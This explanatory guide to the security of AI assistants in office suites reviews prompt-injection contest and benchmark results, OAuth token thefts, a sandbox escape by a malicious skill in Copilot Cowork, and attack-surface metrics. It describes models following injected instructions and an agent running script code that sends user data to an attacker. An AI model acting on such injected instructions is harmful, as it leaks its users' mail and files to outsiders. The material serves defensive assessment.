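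A model's resistance can also vary between scenarios in ways an average doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, since contestants knew more than a real attacker usually would. But the rates are averages over contestants of very different skill, and a determined expert could do better. The researchers warn against reading the rates as a measure of security in actual use, and against dismissing low rates, since an agent may process thousands of outside items a day.

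In INFUSE, the average success rate was 19.6 percent across 19 models and 26,220 attacks without added defences, compared with about 3 percent of all attempts in the contest. The two rates are not directly comparable because the contest counted every participant's failed experiments and usually required the attack to stay hidden, whereas INFUSE used 56 prepared attacks and did not require concealment. INFUSE's agents could also run any command in their test environment, and few office assistants have that much access.

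INFUSE's attack success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 percent. The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, resulted from a spending limit that cut its runs short and, according to the study, should not count as robustness. GPT-5 followed the injected instruction in 26.3 percent of attacks, often treating it as a necessary step in the job. It completed the user's own task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs, so a user would often have received exactly what they asked for.

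Both studies found that a model's scores on general capability tests were only weakly related to its resistance to injection, and in the contest the relation was not statistically significant. Resistance also depends on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models in two commercial coding products, only 22 percent worked again. An attack success rate measured in one product is therefore a poor guide to the same model's resistance inside Copilot or Gemini for Workspace.

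Vendors have replaced many of these models since. For newer models, readers can check the system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. An attack success rate in the card is useful only if readers can also tell from the card how many tries the attacker had, whether the product's other safeguards were on, and whether the test involved tools like those in the suite. The choice of attacks matters too. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared public collections of injections and found that common benchmarks cover only part of the range of techniques. Attackers in a contest that allowed them to adapt favoured techniques that the benchmarks under-represent.

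### Why a low success rate may not be enough

Suppose that each hostile message has a 0.5 percent chance of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single message fails is 0.995. The chance that 200 messages all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent:

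1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The top row assumes a hypothetical model ten times as resistant as the best one in the contest. The middle row uses the lowest rate in the contest, and the bottom row uses the highest.

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
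| 8.5% | 83% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the model becomes ten times better at resisting attacks, an attacker needs ten times as many messages for the same chance of success. This helps against attackers who write each message by hand, but less against those who have automated the work.

The 63 percent figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers reuse wording, so it is not a forecast. In the contest, one family of nearly identical attacks, all written by a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack that has succeeded once therefore has a far higher than 0.5 percent chance of succeeding the next time, while most of the others may never work, however often someone sends them.

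Because of this clustering, the 63 percent figure is too high for an attacker who repeats one idea and too low for one who learns from failures. Attackers can rent their own tenant, experiment there until something works, and then send the victim a single message. They may not need to experiment on the same model, since the 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models tested, at rates between 44 and 81 percent. One effective message could work at many companies on the same day because they all use the same assistant.

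The number of injection attempts an organization faces is also uncertain. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, an assistant would rarely encounter one by chance while browsing. Google measured a 32 percent rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure covers email, where attackers can choose their targets.

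The same arithmetic limits what an organization can learn from its own tests. If a hired team makes 200 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5 percent would take about 600 attempts without a success, and the team would have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

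## Checking connectors, add-ons and suppliers

A suite assistant can give other companies access to an organization's data, and tests in the organization's own tenant do not cover those companies' systems. An attacker who breaks into one of these companies may find working credentials for hundreds of its customers. The security lead has to find out which companies have access, how much data they can reach, and how quickly the organization could revoke that access.

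### Whom the organization ends up trusting

A connector lets an assistant read from or act in another system, such as a customer database, and usually depends on a stored credential for that system. An agent from the vendor's marketplace may run on its developer's servers and send the tenant's data there. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an employee adds to an agent to do a particular job, and its author may be someone the organization doesn't know. External model providers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI for Copilot, receive the text of requests.

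These suppliers have their own subcontractors, and the list changes. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security page of a sales software company, announced three new subprocessors between February and May 2026. A customer that reviewed the company in January would have had an outdated list by June, even if it hadn't changed any settings.

Token theft and attacks through malicious add-ons are different, though accounts of supplier incidents often confuse them. In a token theft, an attacker steals a credential held by a supplier and uses it directly, so the language model need not be manipulated or even running. In an attack through a malicious add-on, the agent does the damage. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens and trusted plugins as separate routes of attack. A malicious plugin can persist through its own updates, whereas access through a stolen token ends when the token stops working.

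### How an OAuth token works

Many connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another on a user's behalf without being given the user's password. For example, an employee might link a note-taking app to the company's mail.

1. The app sends the employee to the suite's own sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes, such as reading mail or editing files.
2. The employee signs in with a password and, if the company requires it, a second factor such as a code from a phone, then approves the list. The app never sees the password.
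3. The suite issues two tokens to the app. The access token opens the data but expires fairly soon. The refresh token lasts longer, and the app uses it to get new access tokens.
4. The app stores the tokens. Agarwal, in *What the Vercel Context AI incident means for you*, explains that they sit on the app maker's servers, so that the app can fetch data on the user's behalf.
5. The app presents the access token with each request. The suite checks that the token is valid and covers the data, then sends the data. When the token expires, the app gets another, and nobody has to sign in.

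The user needs the password and the second factor only in step 2. A thief who copies the tokens from the app maker's servers starts at step 5, after the sign-in has succeeded. An ordinary access token works for whoever presents it. To use a refresh token, the thief usually also needs the app's own secret, but the app maker may keep that in the same place. According to Oasis Security's *The Gainsight*, refresh tokens often last up to 90 days, and stealing one is comparable to stealing a long-term password.

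### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many companies connected it to their customer records in Salesforce, and Drift's maker, Salesloft, held an OAuth token for each connection.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, to reconstruct the break-in. According to the findings Clari/Salesloft published, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

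*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google threat-intelligence report, dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder queried accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and searched it for passwords and cloud-service keys. The attack did not exploit any vulnerability in Salesforce itself.

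Customers paste passwords into support requests, so a sales database can contain them. Cloudflare (2025), a network-services company, published a detailed account of how an intruder stole the text of its support cases. The intruder first logged in on 12 August, spent several hours on 14 August learning how the support system worked, and copied the text on 17 August in just over three minutes. The intruder then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It found 104 API tokens for its own services in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

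Nobody could have responded within those three minutes, but the first login came four and a half days before the export. Drift's genuine traffic came from a published set of network addresses, so an alert on traffic from any other address would have given Cloudflare a chance to stop the theft.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after the export and three days before they notified Cloudflare. Salesloft later said it had invalidated every affected OAuth token by replacing the keys that identify Drift to other services. But customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, in each connected application.

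On 28 August, Google's researchers reported that the theft went beyond Salesforce. The intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, had not been told it was affected, but it investigated and found one exposed mailbox. A customer that hears nothing from a supplier therefore has only weak evidence that it is safe.

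Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). Later accounts dropped the qualification. For instance, Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the attackers compromised over 700 organizations. The number that lost data may be lower.

At least one target, Okta, lost no data. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the thieves tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce data, but Salesforce refused the request because it came from an IP address Okta had not approved. Okta uses the episode to promote its identity software, but this control is a Salesforce setting. It took considerable work to configure, and Okta says many other services don't offer it. An address list also wouldn't stop a thief who sent requests from the supplier's own servers. Another protection, DPoP,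 ties a token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

The thieves did not need to use the chat agent, so a language model more resistant to prompt injection would have made no difference. Buyers who ask only about a product's defences against prompt injection would miss this risk.

### Gainsight, three months later

Gainsight, which makes software for managing existing customer relationships, also connects to Salesforce. Gainsight says Salesforce contacted it on 19 November 2025 about requests that used tokens issued to Gainsight's connector but did not come from Gainsight's systems. The *Cybersecurity Alert* on the incident from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, dates the unauthorized access from 23 October to 19 November, more than twice as long as the known period of the Drift thefts. Salesforce again revoked all the tokens and removed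 the apps from its marketplace.

Counts of the victims differed widely. Gainsight knew of three affected organizations on 21 November (Nudge Security, 2025), while Oasis Security cites Google's estimate that more than 200 Salesforce instances may have been affected. Both figures could be right, because Google's estimate covers possible victims rather than known ones. A customer should treat a supplier's early count as a minimum.

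FINRA also contacted brokerage firms whose suppliers used Gainsight. Such a firm's data could have been at risk through a company that was not on its own list of connectors.

Gainsight then changed how it handles tokens. Parameswaran, its chief technology officer, writes that access tokens now refresh every few hours and that each refresh token works only once. If a thief uses a refresh token first, the genuine app's next attempt to use it should fail, which can reveal the theft. Gainsight later found that Salesforce was also applying a stricter limit, under which customers had to reauthorize the connector every 30 days, even if it was in constant use, and data transfers could stop until they did.

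### Two thefts in 2026

An April 2026 break-in at Vercel, a web hosting company, showed how much access one employee can give an outside application. Context.ai had offered an AI Office Suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its Google Workspace settings apparently let the employee grant this access.

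An intruder broke into Context.ai's cloud environment in March and probably copied users' OAuth tokens. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Workspace account, moved into Vercel's internal systems, and decrypted customers' settings that nobody had marked as sensitive. Such settings can include passwords and API keys. Vercel closed the incident in October.

Context.ai detected the break-in in March, hired investigators and warned one customer. It also shut the product down after the break-in, but the tokens had already been stolen. It learned of the theft only in April, partly from Vercel. An organization that stops using an AI tool, or learns that its maker has shut it down, should still revoke the tool's access in its own tenant.

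In June, attackers broke into Klue, a market-intelligence platform, using a forgotten credential from an abandoned prototype of a connection to another company's product, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. They then collected customers' tokens for services including Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* on Klue says more than a dozen organizations confirmed being affected. Several of them, including LastPass, Huntress and BeyondTrust, sell security products.

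Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) discusses Drift, Gainsight and Klue together. Alerts for suspicious sign-ins often missed the thefts because the requests came through approved applications. Microsoft also describes attackers who phoned employees, posed as IT support and talked them into authorizing a malicious app. This authorization gives the attackers a new token, so they don't have to steal one from a supplier.

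These accounts are relevant to suite assistants because the assistants' connectors often rely on the same kind of credential, and because the Drift Email, Context.ai and Klue tokens gave access to data inside office suites. None describes a theft through Copilot's or Gemini's own connectors.

### When the add-on is the means of attack

PromptArmor demonstrated the other kind of failure on Copilot Cowork. In the demonstration, a user asks Cowork to compare a contract with a proposal, using a skill found online. Cowork runs a script included in the skill, which produces a genuine comparison but also contacts an attacker's server, takes commands from it and sends back the results.

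Cowork runs such scripts in a sandbox that is supposed to block this traffic, but PromptArmor found a way around the block. The attacker could then take mail, SharePoint files, chat history and data from connected plugins, all with the user's permissions. Pressing the stop button did not necessarily end the attack, because programs already running in the background could continue. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and it had been mitigated by 19 August.

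The user had chosen the skill, and the agent ran it as asked with access it already had, so the attack did not require a compromised supplier token. A user who checked the resulting report would have found nothing wrong with it.

| | Token theft | Malicious add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack starts | On the supplier's servers | In a package that someone installs |
| What the agent does | Nothing | Runs the attacker's code or follows the attacker's instructions |
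| Where to look for traces | The connected system's log, under the supplier's app | The agent's activity log and the list of installed skills |
| What ends the access | Revoking the token | Removing the add-on and stopping anything it started |

Microsoft's fix closed the route out of the sandbox, but a malicious skill could still misuse an action the agent is allowed to take, such as sending mail. A trial run may not expose the problem. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plugin that behaves normally until a particular request triggers its malicious behavior. A company should therefore have someone read a skill's instructions and scripts before employees install it, and again whenever it changes. For most office tasks, it would be simpler to allow only skills that the company has written or approved.

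### What AgentRiskBOM adds to a software bill of materials

Buyers of ordinary software can ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, buyers can check which products contain that component. An SBOM might show that an agent includes a web browser, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can send email to outsiders without approval.

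*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a second document that records what an agent is allowed to do. It covers the tools the agent can use, the data it can read and remember, the scope of its credentials, the actions that need human approval, its links to other agents, and the logs it keeps. The document refers to the SBOM for components instead of repeating them. A supplier can mark a field as unknown, so it can complete the document without revealing its secret prompts.

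The format has fixed fields, so software can compare two versions. This matters when an agent's powers change without any change to its model or code, such as when the supplier adds a tool that can write files or switches off a log. Dutta and Moharir call such changes "authority drift".

Researchers described 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and CrewAI, in a new format, and all 13 descriptions were valid. They then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their comparison program detected and correctly classified all 33. This result is limited evidence because every change was to a field that the program was built to compare. The program would also miss any change that a supplier didn't declare in the description.

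Another test scored each format on how much it can record across 16 categories. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an ordinary SBOM scored 1, and two existing formats for AI models scored 1.5 and 2. But Dutta and Moharir chose the categories, including 13 that none of the older formats was designed to cover. The scores therefore show that the formats do different jobs, rather than that AgentRiskBOM does the same job better.

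The researchers also used 52 risk scenarios to check whether a reviewer could see from each format that a risk applied. They did not attack a running agent or test a commercial suite assistant. Two methods of scoring risk ranked the agents in a broadly similar order but gave them the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46 percent of the time. Such a score is therefore a poor basis for a buyer's pass mark.

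The findings on logging are more useful. Agents that answer from retrieved documents, the type most like a suite assistant, averaged only 21 out of 100 for how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident from their logs. Coding agents scored highest, at 34.6. These figures cover a few open-source projects, but they are a good reason to ask any supplier what its agent records.

The document also has a limit. In the Drift case, it could have shown customers what Drift's tokens gave access to, but not that someone was inside Salesloft's GitHub account.

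### Reviewing the connectors

1. **List every grant.** Export the authorized applications from the suite, the customer database and the chat system, and add installed skills and marketplace agents. The agent registry helps but may not show an app that an employee connected alone. Record each app's supplier, permissions, owner and last use, and who approved it. An entry might read: "Meeting-notes app, can read all files of 14 users, approved by a former sales manager, last used in May, no owner."

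2. **Start with the most powerful permissions.** An app that can read every mailbox deserves attention before one that can see a user's name. Ask the owner which task needs each permission, and replace an "all files" grant with access to one folder where the product allows it. Microsoft's Defender now flags highly privileged Salesforce apps and gives each connected app a risk score from 0 to 100, which can help with the order of work.

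3. **Remove what nobody uses.** Microsoft suggests looking for apps that have been inactive for 90 days or more. Check first for jobs that run once a year, such as an audit export. Revoke the grant in the organization's own systems, because deleting the app from a laptop leaves the supplier's token valid.

4. **Control new grants.** Require an administrator's approval for apps that want broad access to mail or files, and for skills from outside the company. Someone has to answer these requests within a day or two, or employees will look for a way around the rule.

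5. **Limit where tokens work.** Ask each supplier for the network addresses its service uses, and accept its tokens only from those. If the connected system can't enforce this, set an alert for other addresses and for unusually large exports. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that both suppliers had declared their address ranges before the attacks.

6. **Search the connected data for passwords and keys.** Thieves searched the Drift data for them, and the organization can look first. Replace any that turn up, and give customers and staff a safer way to send credentials to support.

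7. **Rehearse revocation.** Choose a connector, cut it off at a quiet hour and time how long it takes. Include API keys, which the supplier may be unable to cancel. Note what stops working: when Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, sales staff could no longer import Salesforce records, and forecasts became stale or unavailable. Then practise reconnecting with new credentials. During the real incident, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and restored them one at a time, a job that would go badly without a list.

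8. **Ask suppliers for their own inventory.** It should name the models, tools, connectors and subcontractors behind the product, say where the supplier stores customers' tokens, and give the date of the last change. AgentRiskBOM's fields make a reasonable questionnaire even if the supplier has never heard of the format. Ask too when the supplier last removed unused credentials from its own systems, since the Klue thieves got in with one. The duty to keep these answers current belongs in the contract.

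## Measuring how much the attack surface has grown

An organization that has listed its AI features, connectors and attack paths may still not know whether it is more exposed than a year ago, or which of two proposed repairs would help more. Researchers have tried to measure such differences since 2003, first for operating systems and more recently for AI agents. These measurements can help if the people using them understand what they are based on.

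### Where the metric came from

In 2003 Michael Howard of Microsoft scored several versions of Windows by counting features that attackers often exploit, such as open network connections and guest accounts, and weighting each one. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, describes a version of the score with 20 kinds of feature. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist.

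One of the paper's observations applies closely to bundled assistants. With the web server running on both systems, Windows 2000 scored better than NT 4.0, which matched its reputation. But only Windows 2000 came with the web server already on, so a fresh copy of the newer system was the easier target. Many of the Windows 2000 users hit by the Code Red and Nimda worms, including one of the paper's authors, did not know they were running a web server.

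Howard chose the features and weights from the history of attacks on Windows, so the method needed an expert and did not transfer easily to other software. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, set out a more general method, and a journal article, Manadhata and Wing's *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), followed. The method describes the attack surface as a triple, a set of three lists:

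- **Methods** are the pieces of program code that receive data from outside or send data out. They are the program's entry and exit points.
- **Channels** are the connections through which an outsider reaches the program, such as a network port.
- **Untrusted data items** are stored things, such as files, that both the program and an attacker can use. An attacker can write to a file that the program reads later.

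Each item on a list counts as its damage potential divided by the attacker's effort:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes it over gains that privilege. The effort needed to attack it depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Adding the contributions on each list gives three totals, which are not combined.

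### Two mail servers compared

Manadhata and colleagues tested the approach on Courier and Cyrus, two programs that let people read mail stored on a server. They gave a privilege score of 5 to methods with full control of the machine, 4 to those running under Cyrus's own account, which can open every user's mail, and 3 to those with an ordinary user's rights. They set effort at 1 for methods anyone could call, 3 for those that required a login and 4 for those that required administrator access. A method with full control that anyone could call counted 5 ÷ 1 = 5. If only logged-in users could call it, it counted 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67.

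| | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Cyrus has the smaller attack surface for methods and data items, but Courier has the smaller one for channels because Cyrus opens an extra connection for editing mail filters. The measurement technique gives no overall ranking. An administrator who worries most about an intruder taking control of the machine should compare the methods and choose Cyrus, while one who wants few open connections should choose Courier.

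The paper lists 522.00 for Courier's methods, but this is an arithmetic error, since its printed counts and weights give about 473.67. Cyrus scores lower either way, but anyone who adopts the method should recalculate the totals instead of copying them.

The work also required each program's source code, which was more than 30,000 lines long. The researchers used software to find the methods that exchange data with anything outside the program, but they could not trace every method that receives such data indirectly, so they describe the results as underestimates.

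### What the validation supports

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced system administrators. Nineteen agreed that a measurement of attack surface should include methods, nineteen agreed on channels, and seventeen on data items. Only fourteen agreed that the ratio of damage potential to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use any of these, and four disagreed.

The researchers also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006, which yielded 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Flaws in more privileged code tended to have higher severity ratings, and flaws that required more access rights tended to have lower ones.

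This evidence for the metric's components is reasonable but weaker than it first appears. Nearly every software flaw is in some piece of code, so we would expect a bulletin to mention a method. Microsoft bases its severity ratings on a flaw's impact and how hard it is to exploit, and the metric uses much the same two factors. The analysis therefore shows that the metric is consistent with Microsoft's judgement, but not that attackers break into high-scoring systems more often. Manadhata and colleagues write that they had validated the steps of the method but not the measurements, and left the comparison with real attacks for later.

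One persuasive anecdote is the Sasser worm, which exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had restricted the same interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version. Requiring more effort from attackers helped even though the flaw was still there.

### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The scorer chooses the weights. To find out how much that choice matters, Manadhata and colleagues compared two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, under many different weights.

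| Privilege weights (full control, special account, ordinary user) | ProFTPD, methods | Wu-FTPD, methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
| 37, 20, 3 | 1,785.3 | 1,672.1 |

The effort weights also differed between the two rows. ProFTPD looks safer in the first row and Wu-FTPD in the second, although the code of both programs was unchanged. ProFTPD runs some of its methods under a special account that can open every file on the server. Such an account has less than twice the weight of an ordinary user in the first row and nearly seven times the weight in the second.

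The researchers recommend a medium gap of about 3 to 14 between neighbouring privilege levels. The number of entry and exit points largely decides the result when the gaps are smaller, while privilege largely decides it when they are much larger. This advice is based on a few programs, but a buyer can usefully ask any vendor that presents a security score whether the ranking stays the same with different weights.

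Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, used wider gaps between weights when they measured part of SAP's business software. Three successive versions scored 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298.44. In the third, SAP's developers reduced the score by moving one public interface to internal use, but new features raised it by more. SAP's scores are about ten times Courier's, but they don't show that its software is ten times as exposed, because the weights differ and SAP's engineers helped set them through their own analysis of likely attacks. The measurement tool also needed SAP's source code, which few customers of an office suite could get from their vendor.

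### Scoring an assistant

A customer can still roughly estimate the score by treating each visible feature as one method. The example below uses an invented assistant and scores only methods. A feature's privilege is 5 if it can reach data across the tenant, 3 if it can reach a single user's data and 1 if it can reach only public data. Its effort is 1 if any outsider can use it and 3 if the attacker needs a guest account.

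The assistant has five entry points and three exit points. Four of the entry points are part of the ordinary assistant, and the fifth is an agent that answers support tickets from the public and runs on an account with access to the whole tenant. The organization then considers removing web results and image display and limiting the ticket agent to public data.

| Feature | Privilege ÷ effort | Before | After |
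|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mail | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reads invitations | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reads web results | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 | Removed |
| Reads files from guests | 3 ÷ 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket agent | 5 ÷ 1, then 1 ÷ 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Displays images | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 | Removed |
| Displays links | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sends messages | 3 ÷ 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **14** |

The score falls by 10 points, or 42 percent. If the tenant-wide weight is 10 instead of 5, the first total rises to 29 and the second stays at 14, a fall of 52 percent. With privilege weights of 1, 9 and 17, the kind of gap Manadhata and colleagues recommend, the totals are 74 and 40, a fall of 46 percent. The three changes together look worthwhile under any of these weights.

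The weights matter more if the organization has time for only part of the work this quarter. At the original weights, limiting the ticket agent cuts 4 points, and removing web results and image display cuts 6. At a tenant-wide weight of 10, limiting the ticket agent cuts 9 and becomes the better choice. The two options are equal at a weight of 7, so the team has to judge, for its own data, whether tenant-wide access is more or less than seven times as bad as access to public data. It is better to debate that judgement openly than to leave it implicit in a spreadsheet.

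The score also leaves out how well the assistant resists attack. "Effort" covers only access rights, so a hostile email counts the same whether or not an injection classifier screens it. If the vendor switched to a model ten times as resistant, the total would still be 24. The score doesn't cover the amount of data behind each feature either, and the count of reachable files is a better guide to that.

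### Counting the paths

Measuring an attack surface by adding up its features leaves out how those features interact. Howard and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the Windows score, which added up services and network connections separately and so could not distinguish a connection opened by a powerful service from one opened by a weak service. The problem is more serious for an assistant, because one model may link every input to every output.

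A grid of entry points against exits, like the one used for tracing paths, takes these links into account. If every entry point of the invented assistant can use every exit, the number of paths that could leak private data is the product of the two counts:

before: 5 entries × 3 exits = 15 paths

after: 3 entries × 2 exits = 6 paths

The ticket agent is no longer in the second count because it has no private data left to leak, although outsiders can still write to it. The number of paths falls by 60 percent, and the score falls by 42 percent.

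The difference is largest when an organization closes every exit. The score would fall only from 24 to 15, since the five entry points would remain, but no path for theft would be left. The score is still useful then, because some attacks do harm without any data leaving.

The path count depends on the assumption that everything connects. If the ticket agent can only send replies and cannot display images or links, the first count is 13 instead of 15, and the drop is 54 percent. A team that has drawn its paths can count the real ones instead.

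Cutting the number of paths by 60 percent also may not cut thefts by 60 percent. An attacker needs only one path and may switch to another when the first one closes. ReLeak, by the same researchers as EchoLeak, made such a switch. The paths may also share a control, so a single failure opens several at once.

### Do agents' attack surfaces multiply?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook published in October 2026, claims that as an agent adds tools, memory, credentials and links to other agents, its attack surface grows with "the product of the additions rather than their sum" (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). The book gives no measurement for this, but it does explain one mechanism. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both can send the files out.

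*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) gives a formula for attack surface that multiplies the number of an agent's functions, the number of outside parties it deals with, its complexity and the persistence of its memory, then adds up the results for all agents. Doubling the first two would quadruple an agent's score. If having no lasting memory counts as a persistence of 0, an agent without it would have no attack surface, however many tools it had. But attacks such as EchoLeak did not depend on lasting memory.

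The invented assistant shows when multiplying entry points by exits matters. Suppose the vendor adds an ability to create files, which gives the assistant a fourth exit. The score rises from 24 to 27, or 12.5 percent, while the number of paths rises from 15 to 20, or a third. If the vendor also adds a sixth entry point, there are 24 paths. Of the nine new paths, five come from the new exit, three from the new entry point and one from the combination of the two. For a single update, then, multiplication and addition give similar answers. They diverge when the assistant grows a lot. Doubling both the entry points and the exits would double a simple count of features but quadruple the paths, from 15 to 60.

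This arithmetic cannot prove the claim, however, because the choice to add or multiply determines whether the attack surface appears to multiply. To test the claim, someone would have to attack a real product before and after something is added to it and compare the results. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of one AI agent, proposes a measure that could support such a test. For each exposed interface, the measure takes the chance of a successful attack, estimated from repeated trials, and multiplies it by factors that include the impact and the gain in privilege. The paper then defines a "curvature", which is positive when exposure grows faster than the agent's capabilities.

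An attack surface can also grow more slowly than the number of tools. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined an agent with 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start and the rest appeared only after a search. The agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions into ten kinds of effect, such as writing files or using the network. The first 43 covered all ten, so the other 100 added convenience but no new kind of effect. One of the visible tools was a command line, which can do the work of many others. Because this is a single agent's classification of its own tools, the result is an illustration and not a general finding.

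Multiplying the number of inputs by the number of outputs gives a fair estimate of the possible theft paths in a suite where one model connects most inputs to most outputs, but it is a poor general measure of risk. A tenth way to read public web pages may add very little risk, whereas the first way to send data out of a system makes theft possible through every input.

### Newer measures for agents

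Older metrics measure what a system exposes, while several recent ones, including three from Dehghantanha's survey, measure what an agent does, or could do at a given moment.

#### Unsafe Action Rate

The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy, for instance by sending a file to an outsider. An agent that breaks a policy in 10 of 100 scenarios has a rate of 10 percent. The scenarios can be hostile or harmless, so a tester could halve that rate to 5 percent by adding 100 harmless scenarios in which the agent breaks no policy. A buyer should therefore ask for the rate on hostile scenarios alone.

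Buyers should also check that a vendor is not quoting the Policy Adherence Rate, the share of individual actions that comply with policy, in place of the Unsafe Action Rate. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions in each of ten hostile scenarios, and exactly one action is forbidden in each of five scenarios. The same test gives an Unsafe Action Rate of 50 percent and a much better-sounding Policy Adherence Rate of 97.5 percent.

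Rates from different tests don't combine well either. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a way to control agents' tools, notes that one benchmark separates direct harm to the user from theft of private data, while another separates partial compromise from an attacker's final success. It reports each benchmark's own measure instead of merging them into a single success rate.

To calculate the Unsafe Action Rate, a tester needs permission to attack the product, a written policy and complete logs of the product's actions. Dehghantanha recommends running each scenario several times, since a model may behave differently each time, and using an independent judge, because the system should never grade itself.

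#### Privilege-Escalation Distance

One measure of the attack surface is the smallest number of steps from untrusted input to a privileged action, counted on a map of which parts of the system can influence which others. More steps mean more barriers between the two. For example, an email might enter the search results, pass from there to the model and lead the model to send a message, which makes three steps. If a person has to approve the message, there are four.

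By default every step counts the same, so a careful human check adds no more distance than a check by an employee who approves everything. The measure can also miss improvements because it uses only the shortest route. For example, removing web results and image display from the invented assistant would not change the distance from an email to an outgoing message. An accurate map has to include the vendor's own stages and background services. A customer would probably have left off the file processing that leaked data in ReLeak.

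#### Retrieval Risk Score

The Retrieval Risk Score measures the risk of the documents an assistant has gathered for one answer. Each document receives a risk value based on factors such as its source and whether it contains instructions. The score is the average of these values, weighted by how much the answer relies on each document.

Suppose an assistant retrieves two internal reports with a risk of 0.1 each and a stranger's email with a risk of 0.9. If the answer relies on each report for 40 percent and on the email for 20 percent, the score is:

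(0.4 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.26

The result looks low even though one of the three documents may be hostile. The problem is worse if the weights come from the answer's citations, one of the methods Dehghantanha suggests. An email that prevented the assistant from citing it, as EchoLeak's did, would have a weight of 0, and the score would fall to 0.10 during a successful attack. A security team would do better to look at the highest risk in the set as well as the average. Both measures require the vendor to disclose everything the assistant retrieved, including what it did not cite.

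#### Visible risky tools

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) counts the medium-risk and high-risk tools an agent can call at each step. An agent summarizing an email does not need tools for sending or deleting mail, and if those tools are available, hidden instructions in the email could cause the agent to use them. A related measure counts risky tools that are available before the required authorization, such as confirmation of the recipient. A third weights tools by severity, counting each high-risk tool as 4 and each medium-risk tool as 1.

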